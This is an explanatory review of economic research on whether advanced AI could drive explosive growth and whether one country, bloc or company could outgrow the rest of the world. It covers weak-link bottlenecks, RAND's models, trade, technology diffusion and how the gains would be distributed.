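*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) gives an early estimate of how fast an economy of artificial workers could grow. In Hanson's model, the price of computers halves every two years, and firms build as many machine workers as they can use. Growth in world output rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If a fifth of labour's contribution still had to come from people, perhaps because customers wanted a human to serve them, output would double every 27 months. Hanson considered these estimates conservative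 because technology in the model improves at a fixed pace, however large the economy becomes.

Artificial workers could also do research, which would create a second loop. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a similar loop operated for most of history. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400, and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The loop stopped in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. It would start again if more output could pay for more AI researchers.

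To show how strong this loop might be, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25 per cent, allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling the number of workers and machines, including those in research, would therefore multiply output by about 2.5. If output more than doubles whenever inputs double, the economy grows faster as it gets bigger. Even if a shortage of land meant that doubling the workers and machines raised production by only 60 per cent, output would still roughly double once the better technology was included.

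Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. The steady growth of frontier economies over the past 150 years is evidence against it, but a curve fitted to 12,000 years of world output reaches infinity in 2047. Output cannot become infinite, so growth must depart from the curve at some point, but the curve cannot be used to predict when. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90 per cent confident that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. But the survey included no information about AI or the long-run growth record, and the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average.

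### When half the work stays slow

Suppose that an economy has two halves that depend on each other, such as designing buildings and constructing them. Let its output be

1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

where A and B are the amounts of work done in each half, and both start at 1. AI then automates the first half.

| Work in the automated half (A) | Work in the other half (B) | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
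| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 20 |

Even an unlimited supply of A only doubles output, because B becomes the bottleneck. If everyone who used to produce A could move to producing B and be equally productive there, B would double and output would reach four times its original level. After that, output can keep growing quickly only if B does too.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this reasoning to AI and argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones of Stanford, who co-wrote the paper, calls such tasks "weak links".

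Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the effect of making some tasks unlimited. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where a is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below 1. In the example above, both are 0.5. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

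Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, an unlimited supply of such work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. But at 0.5 the gain would be 50 per cent, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the economy as a whole, but these measure how easily capital replaces labour, while σ here measures how easily one task replaces another, which may be harder.

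The formula also assumes that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. If all the labour released from cognitive work were just as productive elsewhere, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 80 per cent. The true gain would probably be between the formula's figure and this one, since an accountant can retrain as a nurse or an electrician but needs time.

History gives some support to the weak-links argument. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, yet growth did not speed up. They got these percentages by having ChatGPT assess lists of tasks, a method they call "heroic". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's point that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user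 is not 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. This second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are probably too early.

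### What happens when AI can do the other half

In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth explodes before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. If 3 per cent of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AGI could bring explosive growth, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, the essential tasks that hold back output. The largest gains would therefore be delayed.

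Much of the disagreement is therefore about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their different views of bottlenecks.

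Output could rise many times over even before AI can do every task. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of tasks in unlimited amounts, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output rises tenfold if nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it rises 100-fold if all the workers and machines released from those tasks can move to the remaining tenth. A 100-fold rise would mean growth of more than 30 per cent a year if it took 17 years, but only about 6 per cent a year if it took 80.

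AI would not supply unlimited work, however. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million artificial workers, fewer workers than the American labour force has. If AI increased the amount of work on every task tenfold, output could rise only tenfold, even with full automation. Shortages of chips, power stations and robots could therefore hold back growth even after AI had learned to do every job.

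### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, considers growth of 30 per cent very unlikely. In his review of Davidson's report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he objects to the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. The ratio depends on a very uncertain estimate of ancient growth, which may have been close to zero. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by about three percentage points, and reaching 30 per cent would require a rise nine times as large. Davidson accepts that this weakens his argument, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed growth of 3 per cent in the same way.

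With growth of 30 per cent a year, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years. Benjamin Jones rounds this to 1,000, and notes that Americans today have only about 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starvation. Growth this fast would make airports, factories and skills obsolete within a few years, and their owners would fight to protect them. Governments already struggle to help workers displaced at ordinary rates of growth.

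Davidson answers that much of the increase might not need new infrastructure. World output is about $10,000 a person each year, while some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would take a 100-fold increase in output, or about 18 years of growth at 30 per cent, using only kinds of goods that already exist. AI could also give everyone excellent medical, legal and business advice. But some of what rich people buy is in fixed supply, such as houses in the centre of Paris, and building a large house for everyone would take a lot of construction.

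Benjamin Jones also explains why great progress in one industry can have little effect on GDP. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent, because food became much cheaper. People now spend more on services that have not become much easier to provide, such as treatment for a broken limb.

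More machines do not always help, even where AI can do the work. Self-driving cars could replace every taxi driver, but adding more cars would not get passengers home sooner and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require new inventions, and those might require slow experiments. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test a theory, it would have to wait for people or robots to build one.

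Benjamin Jones wrote that machine learning was far from taking over general cognitive work. This claim is less convincing now that AI agents complete many short research tasks without help. His objections about construction, travel and experiments are stronger because they would apply even to a very intelligent AI.

### Other ways growth could stay slow

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. One objection is that governments could restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt restrictions would last, because any country that lifted them could gain enormous wealth and military power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England restricted exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad.

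Natural resources leave a lot of room for growth. People have built on only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land and use energy equal to only about 0.01 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If output could increase 100-fold, it could grow by 30 per cent a year for 17 years. But that rate would require much faster construction than any on record, since even China's economy grew by only about 10 per cent a year during its long boom and by 15 per cent in its best years.

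Automation might also take a long time, particularly for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. Even if AI took over tasks at a steady rate, most of the growth would come at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared. In the two-halves example, automating the first half only doubles output, and the limit on output remains until the second half is automated too.

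Customers may insist on people for some services, just as chess fans still watch human players although computers play better. Employers may also need people to supervise AI that they cannot trust. If people still did a quarter of all tasks and σ were as low as one-third, output could rise only about eightfold. Over a decade, that would be growth of about 23 per cent a year.

Even if each obstacle is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one will can be large. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections "unlikely" and the other four "very unlikely". If each of the five had a 15 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 56 per cent. The real chances are related, because highly capable AI could help to overcome many obstacles at once. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do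 nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

### RAND's comparison of agents and tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2025), uses a model to compare two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more of these agents. In the other, AI is only a tool that helps people do research. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions about AI's cost and ability.

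| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AI tools | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AI agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, growth is 3.8 percentage points faster with agents than with tools, and 4 points faster than without AI. By 2045 the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools. A few extreme simulations account for much of this difference. At the median growth rates, the economy with agents would be only about two-thirds larger.

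The cost of running an agent and the share of output that people invest in compute affect the results most. Agents can do slightly worse than tools when they are inefficient and compute is scarce, as happened in 2 per cent of simulations. The gains are largest when AI does more than 90 per cent of the research, and small when it does between 10 and 50 per cent. This matches the weak-links argument, in which the last tasks to be automated matter most.

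Sytsma assumes that AI agents are perfect substitutes for people, that developers have made them safe, and that society adopts them without disruption. He therefore presents his results as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast. Even so, he calculates that restricting AI to tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if the gain in safety or stability were worth about 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk.

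Economists who forecast the effects of actual AI expect much less growth in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's assumptions and got 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the first estimate would make the economy about 1 per cent larger and the second about 7 per cent larger. In the summer of 2026, Charles Jones still expected AI's effect on overall growth to be modest for a decade or two. Conversable Economist notes, however, that gains in health could matter more to people than gains in GDP.

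### Growth and adoption in 2026

So far, AI's measured effects on the economy are small. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or roughly two months of ordinary growth. The spending is huge, but much of it goes on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman considers it debatable whether the evidence shows that AI has made workers more productive, and thinks any gain is small.

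His estimate measures the effect of building data centres, not the value of the work AI does in them, so it is little help in estimating how fast an economy of artificial workers could grow. Businesses are still far from running on such workers. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In computing and publishing, more than 60 per cent do. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a whole department or only drafts occasional emails with a chatbot.

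In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform the economy and keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. A company that buys an AI agent still has to decide which work to give it, who will check the results and who is responsible for mistakes. After Thomas Edison's first experiments with lighting, electricity took about 50 years to transform American factories and cities.

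Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If checkable work is A in the two-halves example and open-ended work is B, total output could grow slowly despite rapid progress in programming and mathematics. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

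Competition could shorten the delay. Davidson argues that businesses and regions that made full use of AI experts would prosper, and that others would then copy them. New companies could also start with AI workers and have no old departments to reorganise. They would still need customers, permits and often buildings, so such companies would probably appear first among those selling software or advice.

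## Whether a leading economy could outgrow all others

A country could dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew to produce nearly all of the world's output. Its growth would have to keep accelerating, and it would have to stop others from using or copying its technology. Stopping them would be hard, because its own companies could earn a great deal by selling that technology abroad.

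### How a lead in size could grow

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grew by 2 per cent a year, it would still be eight times as large a century from now. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth instead sped up as an economy got bigger, because AGI let it turn output into more workers. He illustrates this with the curve

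Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k is a constant. At any moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
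| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy's output would become infinite after 50 years, so real growth would have to depart from the curve before then. The smaller economy's output would have reached only 2 by then, the level at which the larger one started. The smaller economy follows the same path 50 years later, so a fixed lead in time becomes a growing gap in size, as in AI research.

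In another of Davidson's examples, one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow by 3 per cent a year, so the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up along the same path, still 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. It will then be 128 times as large as the other economy and produce over 99 per cent of their joint output.

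A country's growth rate matters as well as its starting size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries might build up their industry faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. Suppose one country grows by 30 per cent a year, and a rival half its size invests twice as large a share of its output and so grows by 60 per cent. The rival would catch up in a little over three years.

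### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

Davidson's curve treats each country as growing alone. But countries that trade share inputs and inventions, so a trading bloc's total size may matter more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it instead. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. A country with less could not easily bargain for a large enough share, because refusing to trade would shrink the share it had.

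He thinks the country that leads in AI could pass the threshold, and he cites Britain's rise as a precedent. Britain's share of world output grew from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio of the two would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce nearly three-quarters of the total. The same increase would give China two-thirds.

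This precedent is weak. Britain's rise took four centuries, and it is much easier to multiply a share of 1 per cent by eight than a share of 25 per cent. Even at the height of its industrial lead, Britain produced far less than half of the world's output, and other countries adopted its methods and industrialised in turn.

AI that fell short of AGI would probably not take the United States past half of world output either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and leaves AGI out of its main analysis. Apart from Hanson's model of full automation, the highest estimate it cites is that AI would raise GDP by 45 per cent in ten years. If the United States gained that much and no other country gained anything, its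 share of world output would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent.

The Council of Economic Advisers ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies. Including public money narrows the gap, since the Chinese state spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025.

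A group of allies could start above the threshold. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. At 3 per cent growth, that majority would put them only about eight months ahead of everyone else. They would need their output to double every five weeks to turn that lead into 99 per cent of world output. Davidson thinks that doubling within weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but until growth is that fast, the allies would need a larger lead.

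### What it would cost to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps in different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could replace ASML's machines.

Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the world total, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover its original output in about 19 months. A leader might accept that loss to gain lasting dominance. It might also cut its trade gradually so that its output never fell, or threaten to stop trading to get an agreement that left it free to outgrow the others.

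This reasoning depends on everyone losing the same share of their production. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the other countries lost only half of theirs, the leader and the rest of the world would produce equal amounts. The leader might well lose a larger share, because a single country has fewer suppliers to turn to than the rest of the world does.

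### Whether the technology would spread

Davidson finds only one objection to his argument fairly convincing: other countries would copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century, partly by adopting technology others had invented. Followers can start from a finished product instead of making each discovery from scratch, as the leader must.

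The leading country could outgrow all others only if its government banned many profitable sales. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI's work abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches workers in a German factory to build advanced robots. The robots are then in Germany, where they can build the next generation. If several AI companies compete for the factory's business, its owners may also keep most of the profit.

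Such a sale benefits both the American seller and the German buyer, but it reduces America's future share of world output. Neither company has a reason to consider that loss. The government could forbid the sale, but American AI companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

Copying could still be too slow for followers to catch up. Suppose the leader's AI improved products 100 times as fast as people could. If human engineers abroad took six months to copy a product, their version would be behind by 50 years of progress at the human rate. But followers would probably have AI too, their own or rented from the leader's companies, and it would speed up copying as well as invention. A leader would gain most during a short period when it had superintelligence and nobody else had anything close.

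Davidson names two groups that might try to stop diffusion. One is a small group that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to control that country's trade. The other is a bloc of allies, led by the United States, that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and extends today's export controls on chips to AGI. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. Davidson thinks a well-coordinated leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but he is unsure whether diffusion would stop the United States or its bloc from reaching 90 per cent of world output. Excluding other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values and make the United States poorer in the short term.

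### Whether the winners would turn on one another

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

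Davidson doubts this would prevent a bloc from forming. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. Members who shared a belief in democracy might see no reason to split again. If the winner were a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away. This last point assumes the government would still be stronger than the companies and people who owned the AI.

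### Resources in space

A country could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could have vastly more energy than all the others combined.

Davidson is uncertain whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources. Its rivals would have strong reasons to claim their own share or stop it from taking so much. But even if each country took resources only in proportion to its output, expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. A leader that had reached the limits of technology would stop growing while its followers caught up. If it had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before then, its followers could match its technology and still remain much smaller.

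Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would respond with force. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons implies that a country with 90 per cent of world output could not safely dictate to a rival able to destroy its cities.

### Whether one company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before its competitors, use its better models to attract investment, and then buy most of the world's compute. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals.

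With the monopoly, the company would have nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would also need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would therefore have to build machines that could quickly build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months.

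Davidson estimated that soon after AGI arrived, physical capital would double in about a year. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. In a later note, he says the doubling time to use is the one after a software intelligence explosion, when better AI might design machines that multiplied much faster. Faster doubling would make it more plausible that a leader could outgrow everyone else, though competitors would be trying to catch up in AI the whole time.

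A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because a single management team decides what to sell. But its government could tax it, break it up or seize it at any point, and would have strong national security reasons to do so.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when a lead in AGI would keep growing through economic feedback alone. It compares a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, how much hardware they have, and how much other capital they have per person. These gaps determine the gap in income per person, so a follower with a larger population could still have the larger economy.

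The model measures gaps in logarithms. Zero means that the two sides are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. These are the main equations, where each "change" is the change per year:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (usable Δz)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (excess of Δz over Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

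Δx is the gap in technology, Δz in deployment, Δh in hardware, Δκ in capital and Δy in income. The table defines the other symbols and lists the values Sytsma tried.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI helps to build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
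| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

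A λ of −0.14, for example, means that a gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The τ term applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, meaning the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. Hardware then limits the leader's benefit from deployment, so Δh replaces Δz in the first and last equations.

In the version with quick capital, investors immediately supply as much capital as the leader's higher productivity justifies, so Δκ and the income gap both equal Δx + Δz. In the version with slow capital, the capital gap moves 7 to 12 per cent of the way towards the income gap each year. When hardware is plentiful, slow capital only delays the growth of the income gap.

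### When the gap keeps growing

After the temporary head start has faded, the gap grows only if its parts reinforce one another faster than the follower catches up. Suppose hardware is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, so λx is negative. A technology gap of 1 adds ρ to the deployment gap each year. The follower closes part of the deployment gap at the same time, so it settles at about ρ/|λz|. Lessons from that extra use then add βρ/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while catching up removes |λx|. The gap therefore widens if

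βρ > λxλz

If hardware is scarce, the leader can use more AI only by spending some of its extra income on more hardware. When capital adjusts quickly, the gap then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ also appears on the right because new hardware raises income, which pays for still more hardware.

Sytsma gives three illustrative cases without an intelligence explosion. In the "scaling wall" case, neither use nor investment improves AI much. In the "development flywheel" case, use improves AI quickly and better AI quickly finds more uses. The "stable gap" case is in between. The table shows whether each case meets the two conditions.

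| Case | λx, λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, gap closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, gap closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, gap widens | 0.09 > 0.02, gap widens |
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, gap widens | 0.01 < 0.015, gap closes |

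At the scaling wall, a fourfold gap would shrink to twofold in three or four years. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, the gap eventually squares about every four and a half years, so a twofold gap would become fourfold and then 16-fold, even though the follower keeps copying the leader's technology.

The stable gap depends on hardware being scarce. Under that scarcity, a fourfold gap would take about 32 years to shrink to twofold, so it would hardly seem to change over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. If the leader could get enough hardware for its planned deployment, it would pull away. A hardware shortage can therefore protect a follower, but in the flywheel case the leader grows rich enough to overcome the shortage.

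### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade, and capital adjusted quickly or slowly. The gap tended to close in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the version.

In 39 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. With a 24-month head start and quick capital, this happened in 62 per cent of runs. If the two started with equal income per person, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years. If the leader at that point spent a tenth of its income on hardware and the two had equal populations, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match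 one year of the leader's spending.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) did so mainly because the technology gap reinforced itself. In 80 others, the main cause was that the leader invested its extra income in hardware. Only two depended mainly on the feedback loop between use and improvement, because leaders that began with plenty of hardware usually ran short of it as they deployed more AI.

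Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the leader once the income gap had reached fivefold. The more effective policy, "full-stack denial", restricted the leader's access to advanced compute and slowed its research and construction of hardware. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 12 per cent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and 93 per cent of the others. In the self-reinforcing cases where it failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Strong denial that began earlier, when the gap was smaller, prevented a 100-fold gap in up to about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases. Keeping the leader's AI out of foreign markets once the gap was fivefold prevented a 100-fold gap in less than 1 per cent of the self-reinforcing cases and 19 per cent of the others.

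### How much the results depend on the assumptions

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they don't estimate the chance that a real leader would outgrow its rivals. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that about five-eighths of the runs, or about 2,500, assumed that a technology gap would reinforce itself. Of those runs, 78 per cent reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the remaining 1,500 or so.

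At these two rates, a 10 per cent chance of self-reinforcing technology implies about a 13 per cent chance of a 100-fold gap, and a 90 per cent chance implies about 71 per cent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will accelerate its own development, and whether the leader can keep that acceleration to itself.

The upper limit for λx is also uncertain. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. There is no good evidence for any particular value of the leader's share, and if it were a tenth instead of a quarter, the upper limit would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2.

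Among the runs that Sytsma classifies as diverging but that did not reach a 100-fold gap, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Gaps of that size are common among rich countries today. These runs meet the mathematical condition for a gap that keeps growing, but a follower could have decades to respond before the gap became decisive.

Denial also fails partly because Sytsma assumed its effect would be small. Even the strongest version lowers λx by only 0.06, so a leader with a λx of 0.3 would still have 0.24, and its technology gap would still be self-reinforcing. Completely cutting off the leader's chip supply might do much more. However, the United States currently restricts China's chip supply, and China has no equally strong control over America's.

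The equations also keep the follower's rate of catching up fixed, however wide the gap becomes. In practice, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could grow large but eventually level off instead of growing forever. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, although trade is one of the main reasons Davidson doubts that a leader could keep its technology to itself.

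As in the comparison of AI agents and tools, Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under control. If people still had to do some of the work, extra AI would add less to income while deployment was low, which would weaken the feedback. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for forecasting. Governments could track how quickly companies deploy AI, how much of the resulting income is spent on hardware, and how much AI improves through use.

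### Adoption and the rise of great powers

In every simulation, the leader starts level with or ahead of its rival in technology, deployment and hardware. In reality, the country that invents a technology may not be the one that uses it most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), Ding's book argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, not by dominating a few leading ones. These technologies, such as electricity, have uses across the whole economy. Ding draws his evidence from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan (Good Authority, *Who will win the AI race?*, 2025). For example, Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, and Japan was ahead in consumer electronics in the 1980s. But the United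 States used machine tools, and later computers, across far more of its economy, and it remained the largest industrial power.

This offers a different lesson from Britain's rise than the one Davidson draws. Britain gained on the rest of the world because its industries adopted new machines widely, and having the inventions would not have been enough. Similarly, the first country to build AGI might gain little if its hospitals, factories and public offices were slow to use it. A follower with slightly worse AI but faster adoption could grow more quickly.

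According to Lawfare, Ding believes China is much worse at spreading technology through its economy than people usually assume. If so, China might gain less than expected from catching up with American models. But AI has not yet spread widely in the United States either. Only about 10 per cent of American firms were using it to produce goods and services in September 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

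AGI might weaken the historical pattern. Earlier technologies needed many trained people to install and maintain them, which gave an advantage to countries with many skilled engineers. AI that could do this work itself would reduce that advantage. It would also make adoption easier in every country that could buy or copy the AI, so the leader would still have to decide whether to sell it.

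## Who gains and who loses as the effects spread

If several companies sold AGI, most of the gain would probably go to their customers, while a single supplier could keep much more of it. In either case, people who live on wages could lose income even as many products became cheaper. If owners of chips, robots and companies received a growing share of income, governments would have to find new sources of tax revenue. Some writers fear that governments would also lose much of their reason to serve ordinary citizens.

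### Prices and profits

Inventors have usually kept very little of the value of their inventions. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) compared the profits that American non-farm businesses made from innovation between 1948 and 2001 with the total benefit to society. The businesses kept about 2.2 per cent of that benefit, according to the NBER summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* Their share was about 7 per cent at first but shrank as their advantage wore off. Most of the rest of the benefit went to customers.

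During a boom, investors can overlook how little companies keep of the gains from productivity growth. The value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. In Nordhaus's example, a rise of that size would make sense if productivity growth in the sector had tripled and the companies could keep 90 per cent of the gain, about 40 times the share that businesses had kept in the past.

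If AGI were worth $15,000 trillion to the world, as Stuart Russell estimates, 2.2 per cent of that would be $330 trillion, or almost three years of world output. But Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent is an average over many innovations, most of which had competitors, so it is a poor guide to how much a monopolist could keep.

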